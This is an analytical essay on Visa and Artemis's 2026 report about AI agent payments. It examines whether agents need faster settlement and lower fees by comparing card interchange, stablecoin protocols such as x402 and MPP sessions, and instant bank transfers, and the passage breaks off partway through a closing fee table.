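# Visa and Artemis on AI agent payments: do agents need faster settlement and lower fees?

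## What Visa and Artemis said, and how payments work

The card network Visa and the analytics firm Artemis released *Agentic Payments from the Ground Up*, a report on payments by AI agents, on 15 July 2026. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks without a person approving each step. An agentic payment is one that an agent starts with authority from a person or company. For example, an agent might find a flight and pay for it, or buy a little computing time from another program to finish a job.

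Visa commissioned and funded the research, as it discloses at the end of its own article on the findings. Artemis supplied the transaction data, which run to 21 April 2026. Vaughn (2026), in *Visa/Artemis*, names Tim Conrad, who leads Visa's work on blockchain data, as the article's author.

Visa's argument was rather different from the press coverage of the report, which said it found that AI agents need faster settlement and cheaper transactions before they see wider commercial use. Understanding the difference takes some knowledge of how a payment works.

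### Cards

An ordinary card payment involves five parties: the cardholder, the merchant, the issuer, the acquirer and the network. The issuer is the bank that gave the cardholder the card, and the acquirer is the bank or payment company that handles cards for the merchant. The network carries messages between the issuer and the acquirer and works out who owes what. In its annual filing for 2017, Visa calls this the "four party model", the industry's term, which doesn't count the network. Visa also says in the filing that it is not a bank and does not issue cards.

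Say an agent buys a $300 flight with its owner's card. The airline sends the card details to its acquirer, which passes them through the network to the issuer. The issuer checks the account and approves or declines the purchase. This response, called the authorization, comes back within seconds. If the issuer approves, the airline issues the ticket, though no money has moved yet. At settlement, typically a day or more later, the issuer pays the acquirer and the acquirer pays the airline, each deducting a fee.

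The acquirer pays one of those fees, interchange, to the issuer. Visa sets the default interchange rates in the United States and many other countries but generally gets no revenue from interchange, according to its risk disclosures in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. Visa's income depends mostly on how much and how often people spend with its cards, according to Henry Fund (2026), an investment fund at the University of Iowa. People used the cards 329 billion times in 2025.

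The fee a merchant pays to accept a card usually includes a fixed amount per transaction, whatever the size of the purchase. This matters for agents because the fixed amount, though negligible on a $300 flight, is larger than a two-cent payment.

### Stablecoins

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share, so no single bank holds the master copy. Computers called validators confirm transactions and put them in order, and the sender normally pays a fee for this, called gas. A stablecoin is a token on a blockchain that is meant to hold a fixed value. In the usual design, the issuing company holds reserves to keep each token worth one dollar (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Visa launches new platform to provide stablecoin services*). Agents use USDC, issued by Circle, more than any other stablecoin.

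With a stablecoin, the entry in the ledger is the payment, so the seller doesn't get an approval first and the money days later. Once the network treats the entry as permanent, which can take seconds, the payment has finality, meaning that the network can no longer reverse it.

For the same reason, the buyer has no issuer to turn to. A cardholder who never got the ticket can dispute the charge, and the issuer can reverse it, which is called a chargeback. So part of what the seller gains from quicker settlement is protection that the buyer gives up. The phrase is also misleading because cards are already fast at the step a shopper waits for.

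### The argument in Visa's order

Visa divides agentic commerce into two kinds. In macro commerce, an agent buys something for a person, such as a flight or a subscription. These are ordinary consumer amounts, and existing cards handle them well. In micro commerce, one program makes small, frequent payments to another, usually well under a dollar each. It is typically paying for API calls, which are requests for data or a service. Visa thinks both kinds are growing, but it argues for new payment systems only for micro commerce.

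The case starts in 1997, when the engineers who wrote the web's rules reserved a status code, 402 "Payment Required", for a time when paying for a page would be as routine as loading it. That time never came. Visa says fixed card fees made payments under a dollar uneconomic, so the web came to rely on advertising. This is plausible, but Visa doesn't test it. Card fees would have used up a five-cent payment, but it is a guess that readers would have paid five cents if the fees had been lower.

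In Visa's view, two changes have made payments between one cent and one dollar practical for the first time. AI agents have become capable enough to create what Visa calls steady demand to pay for resources at machine speed, and newer blockchains have cut the cost of settling a payment to fractions of a cent. Visa says three less visible technologies also help. Account abstraction lets programmable rules govern a blockchain account, passkeys replace passwords with a check on the user's own device, and sponsored transactions let someone else pay the network fee, known as gas.

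As evidence of demand, Visa cites two protocols, or shared sets of rules by which programs pay each other. Coinbase launched x402, named after the old status code, in May 2025. The payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026. Visa puts the average payment on both at a fraction of a cent, but that doesn't match its own totals. About $15.0 million over 109.6 million x402 payments is roughly 14 cents each, and the MPP figures work out at about 22 cents. The error suggests reading the summary figures with some care, but it does little to weaken the point about card fees, since 14 cents is still a very small sum to put on a card.

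Under the heading "Trust is the hardest part", Visa writes that better rails, or payment systems, "only solve part of the problem". Commerce assumes a human buyer who can answer for a purchase. Nobody has settled who should bear the loss, or how to undo the payment, when an agent buys the wrong thing or someone tricks it into spending.

Visa ends by predicting that cards will handle macro commerce, stablecoins will handle micro commerce, and many jobs will use both. For example, an agent might pay a few cents in stablecoins for fare data and then buy the ticket by card. The technical standards already overlap, since MPP accepts both cards and stablecoins, and several of the card companies' protocols for agents are adding stablecoins.

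### What the press summary changed

The press summary differs from this argument in three ways. It drops the distinction between macro and micro commerce, so a point about two-cent payments becomes a point about everything an agent might buy. It also presents cheap settlement as missing, while Visa says it already exists and is the reason micropayments have become practical. Finally, it leaves out trust, which Visa ranks as the harder problem.

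The headline's mention of speed is odd, because Visa's article has a good deal on what settlement costs and almost nothing on how long it takes. Chris Skinner, a payments commentator who worked from the full report, mentions near-instant finality in The Finanser's *Agentic commerce is about to reinvent payments* as one of the things that make tiny payments viable, but it comes second to cost there too.

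Other coverage of the report had a different emphasis. The Block's *Visa says stablecoins will power micro-commerce in AI agentic economy* (2026) opened with the different roles of cards and stablecoins and included a section on trust. Skinner went further, calling the payment "almost trivial" compared with identity, spending limits and liability. He also relayed the report's view that demand came first and infrastructure followed, which is hard to reconcile with the interpretation that agents still lack the infrastructure they need.

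### Who was paying, and who was counting

Visa has money at stake on nearly every side of this question, starting with cards. In its annual report, Visa (2025) counts more than $40 trillion a year in consumer spending, over half of it still outside cards, which it treats as an opportunity. Agents are part of the plan. In *Agentic Commerce*, Forestell (2026), Visa's product chief, argued that agents would get more online payments approved, which would raise volumes. Ryan McInerney, the chief executive, told analysts two weeks after the report came out that agentic commerce would enlarge the market Visa can address, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Expands Money Movement as Card Spending Accelerates*.

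Visa also has an interest in both of the protocols it studied. It helped design MPP, and Visa (2026) announced a specification and a software kit that let agents pay by card within it. Visa also runs a validator on Tempo, the blockchain behind MPP, and says Tempo rewards validators in stablecoins for assembling blocks. On 14 July, one day before the report appeared, the Linux Foundation (2026) listed Visa among the premier members of the x402 Foundation, which now oversees the x402 protocol.

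Grigera Naón (2026) reported the announcement of Open USD, a new stablecoin, on 30 June, with Visa, Stripe, BlackRock and more than 140 other businesses as partners. Stablecoin issuers earn interest on the reserves they hold, and Open USD shares most of those earnings with its partners, according to The Block's *Visa, Stripe, Coinbase and more join Open USD stablecoin*. On 16 July, the day after the report, Visa launched a platform for banks to handle stablecoins, starting with Open USD. Open USD began trading on 30 September, and Stablecoin Insider (2026) lists Visa's platform among the places where customers can exchange it for dollars. By November, Visa also had a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

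So if cards and stablecoins both have a place, as forecast, Visa will have something to sell whichever one an agent uses. The emphasis on trust also suits Visa's interests, since it charges for fraud prevention and authentication. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they do mean that Visa's support for it shouldn't count for much, and that the claims an outsider can check are worth the most.

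Visa's March announcement complicates this division. In it, Visa extended MPP to cards and named micropayments for API calls among the things agents now do. In July, Visa published the case that fixed card fees make payments of that size uneconomic. The two are compatible if cards take only the larger payments on the protocol, but the March announcement set no minimum.

Artemis interprets blockchain records. These are public, but they show only transfers between accounts, not the reasons for them, so somebody has to decide which transfers count as payments. Visa (2025) reported in a white paper on stablecoins that stablecoin transfers had totaled $33 trillion in twelve months, and that much of this came from trading bots, exchanges moving their own funds, and repeated automatic transfers. Visa worked with Artemis and two other firms on a method for filtering these out.

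Artemis now does something similar for agents. On the podcast Stablecoin Stats, two of its staff discuss its dashboard of agentic payments and how they filter out wash trading, in which one party moves money between its own accounts to make activity look larger than it is. Artemis and Visa have close ties. The podcast Tokenized featured an earlier Artemis report, *Stablecoin Payments from the Ground Up*, in *B2B Payments*, an episode that Visa sponsored and Visa's head of crypto co-hosted.

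### Four questions

The press summary packs several claims into one sentence, and they can come apart. It helps to ask:

1. Do cards cost too much for very small payments, and do stablecoins really cost less?
2. Does it matter to anyone in an agent's purchase how fast the money settles?
3. Do agents, or the people behind them, want to make such payments?
4. Is payment infrastructure the thing that holds adoption back?

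Cost is the easiest to check because fee schedules exist. A complete comparison includes conversion fees, since a seller who takes stablecoins pays little or no gas but may have to pay to turn the tokens into dollars. Settlement speed matters if a party loses by waiting. A program that gets its data as soon as the issuer approves the payment isn't affected by when the seller's bank receives the money. The seller might be, if it has just served ten thousand requests to a buyer it doesn't know.

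Visa's case is weakest on demand. The x402 total it cites covers almost a year and is about a millionth of the roughly $15 trillion that Grigera Naón says Visa settles each year. Such a small total doesn't rule out real demand, but it doesn't show who was paying or for what.

Answering yes to the first three questions would not settle the fourth. Cheap payments could be necessary for micro commerce but change little by themselves if something else stands in the way. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* examined Artemis's own data in May 2026 and identified approval as the obstacle, because agents can propose a payment but wallets still require a person's approval. Forestell (2026), in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?*, saw the difficulty as making agents' purchases secure and reliable and keeping them within the permission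 a person gave.

Card fees are unlikely to be what keeps agents from buying flights. Visa itself says cards already suit macro commerce, so if fees and settlement were the main obstacle, agents should already be buying many flights, and they aren't. In September, McInerney said people were using AI to shop but not yet to pay (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, 2026). Seven weeks later, at the time of Visa's October earnings call, agents were still making few transactions, though those between businesses showed some promise (Hobart-Williams, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, 2026).

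## How an AI agent pays, and how fast

Agents buy little so far, but payment methods for them already exist, and the developers of these methods have published most of the details. The easiest way to compare the methods is to follow one small purchase. Suppose an agent researching a company needs one figure from a data seller it has never bought from, and the seller charges one cent per query.

### x402

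With x402, the payment happens inside the ordinary exchange of messages between a program and a website. The agent's software, called the client, requests the figure from the seller's server. The server responds with status code 402 and its payment terms. The terms in the *x402 Specification v2* example include an amount of 10,000 units of USDC, which is one cent because each unit is a millionth of a dollar. They also include the seller's blockchain address, the network to use and a time limit of 60 seconds.

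The client then signs a permission to transfer the cent and repeats its request with the signature attached. The permission follows a standard called EIP-3009, which lets a token holder sign a transfer that somebody else can submit to the blockchain. The permission specifies the payer, the recipient, the amount, and the period in which the transfer is valid (65 seconds in the example). It also contains a random number, which the USDC contract accepts only once, so nobody can collect the same cent twice.

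A seller can check and submit this permission itself, but Cloudflare's *x402*, a guide for developers, recommends leaving both jobs to a facilitator, which never holds the money. The facilitator checks that the signature is valid, the payer has enough USDC, the amount covers the price, the permission hasn't expired and the terms match the ones the server set. It also simulates the transfer to check that it would go through. Then it submits the transfer and usually pays the gas. On Solana, where the client signs an ordinary token transfer and the facilitator pays the network fee, the facilitator also has to check that the transaction can't take money from the facilitator's own account.

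x402 payments are hard to count because nothing on the blockchain identifies them as such. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) points out that the request and the 402 response take place off the blockchain, so the recorded payment looks like any other EIP-3009 transfer with sponsored gas.

In the standard flow, the agent receives the figure it is buying only after the payment settles. In Coinbase's process, the seller checks the payment, does the work, settles the payment and then delivers the result. According to Polygon, another blockchain that supports x402, the purchase takes two round trips between client and server.

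Doing the work before settling protects a buyer from paying for a job that fails, but the buyer's payment permission can expire before a slow job is finished. If the permission lasts 65 seconds and the work takes two minutes, the seller will be too late to collect. The limit is tighter on Solana, where an ordinary transaction now lapses after about 30 seconds, half as long as before, according to *Solana Alpenglow is live* (Diachuk, 2026), a guide from a company that sells access to the network.

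Sellers can also deliver first and settle later. A facilitator can check a payment in milliseconds and leave the slower blockchain step until afterwards. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) examines the security problems of this design. Coinbase lets sellers save up payments and settle them as a batch. Circle's Nanopayments service similarly collects signed permissions and settles the net amounts in bulk. The client and server still go through the same 402 exchange, but the one-cent payment no longer has its own blockchain transaction.

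If the facilitator times out before the blockchain confirms a transfer, it can report a failure for a payment that then goes through, leaving the seller with money they don't know they have. This fault could affect many sellers. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* counts 263 active merchants on Base, the blockchain started by Coinbase, and one operator's facilitator handles settlement for 195 of them.

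### The Machine Payments Protocol

MPP handles a single one-cent query in nearly the same way, using a "charge", its term for a one-time payment. The client makes a request, gets a 402 response with the terms, and tries again with proof of payment. The server settles the payment before it returns the figure and a receipt, according to MPP's *Charge* documentation page.

MPP differs from x402 at this stage mainly because its designers left the means of payment open from the start. Ryan, Moxey and colleagues (2026), who work at Tempo and Stripe, set out the exchange as a proposed internet standard in *The "Payment" HTTP Authentication Scheme*. Under their draft, a client can list the ways it can pay in order of preference, for example stablecoins on Tempo first and Stripe second. The server gives each set of terms an identifier and must reject a payment if the terms returned with it have changed.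 The draft is still a working document and expires in March 2027.

The bigger difference is the session, in which the agent pays a deposit into a reserve on the blockchain and then draws it down by signing messages called vouchers. A charge on Tempo needs a blockchain transaction for every query, which becomes wasteful when an agent makes ten thousand of them.

Suppose the agent deposits $10. With its first query, it signs a voucher that means "I owe you one cent in total". With the second, it signs one for two cents in total, and so on. The server checks the signature and that the total has gone up by the right amount, then returns the data without contacting the blockchain. Because each voucher covers everything owed so far, the server needs only the latest one to collect. If the agent stops after 300 queries, the server submits the last voucher and collects $3, and the remaining $7 goes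 back to the agent.

One transaction opens the session and another settles it, with 300 payments in between. Tempo's *MPP Sessions* compares this to a gas station, where the pump places a hold on the driver's card and then charges the final amount. The comparison is a good one, but it slightly weakens the argument that agents have outgrown cards, since the card industry has used the same method for years.

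A session takes at least two transactions, though Tempo promises exactly two however long it lasts. Under the more detailed documentation in MPP's *Sessions*, the agent can top up its deposit and the seller can collect payment during the session, and each of these adds a transaction. The sample code collects after $10 of use, 10,000 units of service or 60 seconds, whichever comes first, so a busy hour could bring about 60 settlements. That is still few compared with the thousands of queries an agent might make in that hour.

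Sellers can also use sessions to charge for units much smaller than a query. In MPP's example, an agent pays $0.000025 for each token, or fragment of text, that a language model produces, which is one cent for 400 tokens. The agent can stop paying partway through an answer, and the seller can stop answering if the vouchers no longer arrive.

The drawbacks of this arrangement fall mostly on the buyer. Its deposit stays locked until somebody closes the session or the session expires, and sessions don't close automatically when the agent finishes. An agent with $10 on deposit at each of 50 sellers has $500 tied up. A session also helps only if the agent returns to the same seller. For the single query in our example, a session would be worse than a charge because it needs two transactions instead of one.

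Computer scientists call the general idea a payment channel, and it doesn't depend on Tempo. For example, *A402* (2026) proposes an alternative to x402 that uses channels on Ethereum or Bitcoin and ties each payment to the delivery of the service. It reports delays of under a second in its tests.

### Paying by card

Visa's card specification for MPP, released in March, lets the agent pay for the one-cent query by card. The exchange begins like the others, but the server's terms list the card networks it accepts and include an encryption key.

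The client sends these terms, with an identifier for the card, to a service that issues payment credentials. The service creates a network token, a stand-in for the card number, and a cryptogram, a code that helps show the payment is genuine. It encrypts both so that only the seller's side can read them. The client repeats its request with the encrypted credential attached. The server decrypts the credential and passes it to a payment processor, which asks the card network for authorization. According to the steps in MPP's *Card*, the server returns the figure once the approval comes back, without anyone in the exchange waiting for settlement.

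The format counts in the currency's smallest unit, so the lowest charge in dollars is one cent. A seller can charge for the $0.000025 token only by adding many of them together. The sample code in MPP's *Card charge* uses a $5 charge. MPP recommends the method for single API calls and one-off purchases, which would include our query, but fees may make it a poor choice.

The card route has no sessions, in which one approval covers many small purchases. Visa's software kit supports only one-time charges, so a thousand paid queries require a thousand authorizations. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, makes this its main objection to card systems for agents. It is a better objection than slow settlement, but it concerns how card products work today. The gas station example suggests that a card network could offer agents sessions too.

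A seller can tell from an approved card payment that the account is good, but not whether the software making the payment is a legitimate agent or whether the owner wanted this purchase. Two other protocols deal with these problems, and neither moves money.

Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its requests to a merchant so the merchant can tell a recognized shopping agent from other bots. Visa says its MPP card specification uses this protocol and Visa Intelligent Commerce, its set of services for agents, to provide tokens, authentication and agent identity checks. Nevermined, which makes payment software for agents, has a version of x402 that accepts cards. Its users set spending and time limits when they give an agent access to a card. For Visa cards, an additional step ties this permission to the user's device. Nevermined attributes that step to the Trusted Agent Protocol.

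Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, focuses more on permission. The user signs a digital record, called a mandate, of what the agent may buy, and the seller or a payment company can later check the purchase against it. The protocol works with both cards and stablecoins.

For one-cent queries, a person would have to give this sort of permission in advance, for a whole class of purchases. CryptoSlate found that many wallets still ask their owners to approve each query, in which case the purchase has to wait for the owner to respond, however fast the payment settles.

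### How long each route takes

In this debate, "speed" can refer to any of three delays: the buyer's wait for approval, the seller's wait for the money, and any further wait until nobody can reverse the payment.

| Route | Approval | Settlement | Finality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Seconds or less | Usually one or two business days | Buyer can still dispute the charge after settlement |
| Instant bank transfer | Part of settlement | Up to 10 seconds (legal limit in the EU) | Normally at settlement |
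| USDC on Base | Milliseconds, for the facilitator's check | About 1–2 seconds (figure for similar networks) | Roughly 13 minutes or more, based on Ethereum's design |
| USDC on Solana | Milliseconds, for the facilitator's check | Under a second (target) | About 150 milliseconds for a block (target) |
| Tempo, single charge | Part of settlement | About half a second (advertised) | Same as settlement |
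| Tempo, session | Microseconds, for the voucher check | Whenever the seller collects | About half a second after that (advertised) |

The card figures come from Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey that compares stablecoins with card networks. Other estimates put card settlement at up to three business days, and a weekend can add to any of these times. Li and colleagues also describe instant bank systems, such as Brazil's Pix and FedNow in the United States, which settle between banks at any hour, so fast settlement doesn't require a blockchain. These systems are harder for agents to use at checkout because few merchants have connected them as smoothly as cards.

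Base has the largest gap between settlement and finality. It is a rollup, meaning that it processes transactions itself and then records them on Ethereum. A computer called a sequencer puts the transactions in order and confirms them quickly. *SpexPay* (2026), which proposes a payment system for sharing radio spectrum, reports confirmation times of 1–2 seconds on the comparable networks Optimism and Arbitrum. The payment has Ethereum's full protection only once Ethereum has finalized the record, which takes 13 minutes. *SpexPay* recommends waiting for that, which is sensible for a large sum but impractical for a one-cent payment.

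Figures for Solana's finality published before this autumn are out of date. Solana used to take about 12.8 seconds to finalize a payment, because it waited for 32 time slots of 400 milliseconds each. In early October it finished halving the slots, which cut the wait to about 6.4 seconds. On 21 October it switched to a new method of reaching agreement, Alpenglow, which aims for about 150 milliseconds. Volunteer validators had reached that speed on a test network in May, according to SolanaFloor's *Solana's Alpenglow Logs 100x Finality Gain in First Community Cluster Test*. Diachuk stresses that 150 milliseconds is a target for the validators' agreement on a block. The full payment takes longer, because the agent also has to send it, get it into a block and hear back.

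The fastest blockchains have become much faster since Visa and Artemis published their report in July. If slow settlement was holding agents back, this should help a lot, and usage over the next year will be a fair test of whether it was.

### Does the agent need faster settlement?

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives a typical version of the speed claim, arguing that agents paying a few cents per API call can't rely on cards, which take one to three business days to settle and charge fixed fees. The argument about fees may well be right, but the one about settlement doesn't follow, because the agent gets its data when the issuer approves the charge, not when the payment settles.

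The stablecoin routes are the ones that make an agent wait for settlement. Fast settlement is valuable there because a standard x402 purchase and an MPP charge on Tempo are both designed to include the blockchain transfer in the time the agent waits for a reply.

How much settlement speed matters depends on what the agent is buying. *Agent-OSI* (2026), a paper proposing standards for communication and payment between agents, timed the parts of a purchase on a test blockchain with two-second blocks. When the agent bought something from a generative AI model, the work took about 4.1 seconds and confirming the payment took about 1.8, or 30% of the total. Instant settlement would have cut the wait from about six seconds to a little over four, which would help but seems unlikely to decide whether anyone uses agents. When the agent bought a very light service, confirmation made up about 98% of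 the wait. A public blockchain would generally be slower than the test one.

Our one-cent query is a light service. If the agent makes one query, a payment delay of a second or two doesn't matter. If it makes a thousand, each depending on the answer to the last, a delay of 1.8 seconds per payment adds up to half an hour. At Tempo's advertised half second, the total would be about eight minutes. Paying within a session would add almost no time. A card that took one second per approval would add about 17 minutes, so on these rough numbers it would be faster than a two-second blockchain. If the queries don't depend on each other, the agent can send them all at once, and most of the difference disappears.

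There is therefore a case for speed in long chains of small, quick purchases. A fast check that the seller will get paid helps most there, and it needn't involve settlement. The engineers building these systems seem to agree. MPP sessions, Circle's Nanopayments and Coinbase's batches all settle later than a plain x402 payment does, which would make them worse for agents if every payment needed to settle faster.

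Card networks have far more capacity than agent payments currently need. Visa's cards averaged over 10,000 payments a second in 2025, while the x402 payments that Visa and Artemis counted average about four a second, though agents may send bursts far above that. Tempo also argues that card networks can handle thousands of payments a second and that agents will need a million or more, which may become true one day.

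### Does the seller?

Faster settlement is more likely to benefit the seller than the buyer, because the seller is waiting for the money. Part of the benefit is lower risk. A seller that provides a service now and bills later is giving credit, and the buyer may never pay. Asking for payment in advance avoids this, but then the buyer has to guess how much it will use. MPP's developers say sessions avoid both problems.

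Cards already deal with much of this risk. Li and colleagues explain that when the issuer approves a payment, it places a hold on the cardholder's account and takes on an obligation to pay under the network's rules. During the two days before settlement, the seller is relying on a bank, so it wouldn't matter if the agent disappeared. The cardholder could still dispute the charge, and faster settlement wouldn't remove that risk, because a chargeback can come after the seller has the money.

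An x402 permission gives the seller less protection because it doesn't set any money aside. The buyer could spend the USDC after the facilitator checks the balance but before it submits the transfer. A seller can avoid this problem by waiting for settlement before delivering. If it delivers straight away, it risks a cent per query. Answering 10,000 queries before settling the batch puts $100 at risk, unless the buyer has put down a deposit.

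A session closes this gap because the agent's deposit is locked before the first query. As long as the vouchers stay within the deposit and the session stays open, the seller doesn't need fast settlement for protection and can wait an hour to collect.

The remaining case is the one we started with, where a buyer and seller who don't know each other make one small trade. No bank backs the buyer's payment, and a session isn't worth opening. Fast settlement does protect the seller here, because the seller can require payment first without making the agent wait long for its data. I expect this to matter most for sellers of cheap data that get many first-time visitors. It doesn't matter for an agent buying a $300 flight, because the airline has the issuer's approval and days or weeks before departure.

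The rest of the seller's benefit is better cash flow, which is usually worth little. A seller that takes $1,000 a day by card and gets paid two days later is always owed about $2,000. If it borrows that money at 10% a year, the delay costs $200 a year, or about 0.05% of its $365,000 in annual sales.

The delay is harder on a seller that has little cash and has to pay its own suppliers right away. *The Web4 Agent Economy* describes agents that would earn money and spend it on the data and computing they need. If such an agent were paid by card on a Friday, it might not be able to buy anything until Tuesday, while one paid in USDC could spend the money within seconds. For now, though, most agents have a person or company behind them that could solve the problem by giving the agent a few hundred dollars to start with.

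## What a small payment costs by card and by stablecoin

Settlement speed matters for only a few kinds of purchase. Fees are easier to judge because payment companies publish their prices. The argument that cards cost too much is a good one for very small payments.

### The fee formula

Most card fees have two parts, a percentage of the price and a fixed amount. If the percentage is r, the fixed amount is F and the price is p, the fee takes this share of the price:

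share = r + F/p

As the price falls, r stays the same and F/p grows. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest price at which the fee takes no more than a chosen share, s:

lowest price = F / (s − r)

This works only if s is larger than r, since the fee always takes at least its percentage.

Stripe's *Pricing built for any business model* gives a starting rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents per card charge. The fee on a $300 flight is $9.00, or 3%, and the fixed 30 cents adds little. The fee on a 14-cent payment, the x402 average in Visa's data, is 30.4 cents, more than twice the payment, so the seller would lose about 16 cents on each sale.

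To keep the fee to 10% of the price, for example, a seller has to charge at least $0.30 / (0.10 − 0.029), or about $4.23. A seller whose data costs almost nothing to copy might accept a 20% fee, which lowers the minimum price to $1.76. A seller with thin margins might need a fee of 5% or less, which raises the minimum to $14.29.

The card fee takes the whole price of a sale of about 31 cents. MPP's *Micropayments*, a page that promotes the protocol, uses the same card rate but calls any sale under about 50 cents a net loss. The seller would keep 18.5 cents of a 50-cent sale, which is a loss only if the product costs more than that to provide. Despite this mistake, the card fee would still exceed the average x402 payment, which is well below both figures.

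Stripe wouldn't process a 14-cent card payment from an agent. Stripe's *Machine payments* lists a minimum of 50 cents for agents that pay by card and one cent for agents that pay in USDC.

### What cards charge now

Some card rates suit small sales better than Stripe's. PayPal (2026) charges US sellers 2.99% plus 49 cents for a standard card payment, but they can apply for a micropayment rate of 4.99% plus 9 cents. This micropayment fee is lower than Stripe's only on sales below about $10, because its percentage is higher. On a 14-cent payment the fee is 9.7 cents, and it doesn't fall to 10% of the price until the price reaches $1.80.

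Processors can't cut their prices much further, because they have to cover interchange, the part of the fee that goes to the cardholder's bank. Visa's October 2025 schedule (Visa, 2025) sets typical interchange for an online debit purchase in the United States at 1.65% plus 15 cents. For large banks, whose debit fees are federally capped, it is 0.05% plus 21 cents. Interchange on online credit purchases in the general category is 1.89% to 2.60% plus 10 cents. A 14-cent payment therefore incurs about 10 to 21 cents of interchange. Even if the processor charged nothing, the seller would lose money on a debit sale and keep less than four cents of a credit sale.

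*The Web4 Agent Economy* makes the same argument but uses the wrong rate. It cites a flat 30-cent fee for supermarket debit purchases, but Visa's schedule applies that fee only when the customer uses the card in the store. If an agent bought data online, the 15- or 21-cent rate would apply, which is still far too much for a payment of a few cents.

Visa has lower rates for small purchases. Its "small ticket" debit rate is 1.55% plus 4 cents, and the credit version is 1.90% to 2.20% with a minimum of 4 cents. Both are for in-person purchases. Online taxi and restaurant payments by credit card have no fixed fee, only a percentage with a minimum of 8 cents.

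Visa presents fixed fees as the reason cards don't suit payments under a dollar, but Visa itself sets the default interchange rates. If it offered the small-ticket debit rate to online sellers, interchange would be less than 10% of the price for payments above about 48 cents. The banks that receive interchange might object, but there is no technical barrier to the change. Cards would still be too expensive for payments of a few cents.

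American Express introduced a slightly lower "micro ticket" rate of 2% plus 2 cents on 17 April 2026, according to the consultancy Merchant Cost Consulting. On a 25-cent purchase, the fee is 2.5 cents, or 10% of the price, before the processor adds its own charge. Cards could therefore plausibly handle the upper part of Visa's micropayment range, which runs from one cent to one dollar, if the card companies wanted them to.

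In Canada, however, Visa introduced a network fee on online purchases in June 2026 with a minimum of one US cent per transaction, and it will raise the minimum to 1.25 cents in April 2027, according to TabaPay's *Updates to the Visa Digital Commerce Services Fee (VDCF)*. Unlike interchange, this fee goes to Visa. On a one-cent purchase, the one-cent minimum would equal the full price, before any charges from the bank or the processor.

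Sellers can pay extra to get their card money sooner. Stripe charges 1% for instant payouts on its service for online platforms, and PayPal charges 1.5%, with a minimum of 50 cents. A seller that takes $1,000 a day would pay $10 a day at the 1% rate, while a two-day delay costs it about 55 cents in interest. Most sellers therefore have little reason to pay for faster payouts at those prices.

Instant bank transfers are a third option, and they have no percentage fee. The Federal Reserve charges banks 4.5 cents per transfer and waives the charge on the first 2,500 a month in 2026, according to its *FedNow® Service 2026 Fee Schedule*. A request for payment from the seller to the buyer costs another cent. Customers may pay more because banks and their suppliers set their own prices. For example, CU\*Answers, a supplier to credit unions, charges them 5 cents per transfer plus $100 a month, according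 to its *Per Transaction Pricing for Clients Using RTP or FedNow Service* (2025).

At the Federal Reserve's price, a bank transfer costs 4.5 cents, which is about a third of a 14-cent payment and 10% of a 45-cent one. On the $300 flight, the transfer still costs 4.5 cents, while a card costs $9.00. If low fees were enough to determine how people pay for large purchases, they would use bank transfers.

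### What the stablecoin route costs

Besides gas, a stablecoin payment can involve a facilitator's fee, wallet charges, and conversion to and from ordinary money.

Gas works like a fixed fee because it doesn't depend on the size of the payment. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* estimates that gas for about 136.7 million x402 settlements on Base cost $355,583 in total, or 0.26 cents each, with a range of $96,000 to $554,000, or 0.07 to 0.41 cents each. This estimate relies on 39 transaction receipts from a single day in June 2026. A second estimate in the same study, based on 612 receipts spread across months and facilitators, is $142,996, or 0.10 cents each. The second estimate is probably more accurate because it accounts for the cheaper gas in late 2025, when most of the payments took place.

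Some APIs charge a tenth of a cent per call. Gas for a payment of that size costs 2.6 times the payment on the central estimate, slightly more than the payment on the second estimate, and about 70% of it at the bottom of the range. At this price, a separate blockchain transaction for every call therefore makes no sense if the buyer or seller has to cover the gas.

The dollar cost of gas also varies because Base charges it in ether, whose price ranged from $1,736 to $4,349 over the period studied. At the sampled gas rate, that alone would vary the cost of one payment from about 0.15 to 0.37 cents. A busier network would raise the cost further, so a large rise in agent payments could make each one more expensive.

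Facilitators, which usually pay the gas on x402 payments, have started to recover some of the cost. Coinbase gives sellers 1,000 free blockchain transactions a month, then charges a tenth of a cent each. PayAI's *Facilitator Pricing* lists the same fee after 10,000 free settlements, and PayAI says the fee is meant to cover gas and the cost of connecting to the blockchain. These fees fit the lower gas estimate better. If gas cost 0.26 cents, a facilitator on Base would lose 0.16 cents on each payment it charged for, plus what it spent on the free ones.

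A $0.001 fee is 10% of the price of a one-cent query and 100% of a $0.001 payment. x402 volume on Base fell sharply when the largest facilitator began charging in January 2026. But several large automated payers shut down in the same few weeks, so it is unclear how much of the fall the fee caused.

The buyer's wallet can cost more than both gas and the facilitator. Coinbase's *Pricing* lists a charge of half a cent per wallet operation after the first 5,000 each month, and signing a payment is one operation. Once an agent has used its free operations, a one-cent query costs 1.5 cents. For some wallets, Coinbase also counts a check against the owner's spending policy as an operation, which would bring the total to two cents. An owner can avoid these charges by running their own wallet software, but then must protect the keys themselves.

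The last cost is conversion. Stablecoin Insider's *How to accept stablecoin payments on Stripe* says Stripe charges sellers 1.5% to accept a stablecoin payment, which covers gas, fraud checks and conversion to dollars. If the same rate applies to agents, Stripe earns 0.015 cents on a one-cent payment, and gas on Base would cost it several times that. The fee would cover the gas only on payments of at least about 7 cents by the lower gas estimate, or 17 cents by the higher one. So here too, a larger company would be subsidizing the smallest payments, and it may not want to do so forever.

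Buyers may also pay fees to get stablecoins. Coinbase doesn't charge developers to let their users buy USDC, but the users pay exchange fees. PayPal charges businesses between 1.5% and 2.2% to buy or sell crypto, except for its own stablecoin, PYUSD.

| Type of payment | Rate | Fee on 14 cents | Lowest price for a 10% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card through Stripe | 2.9% + 30 cents | 30.4 cents (below Stripe's minimum for agents) | $4.23 |
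| Card through PayPal | 2.99% + 49 cents | 49.4 cents | $6.99 |
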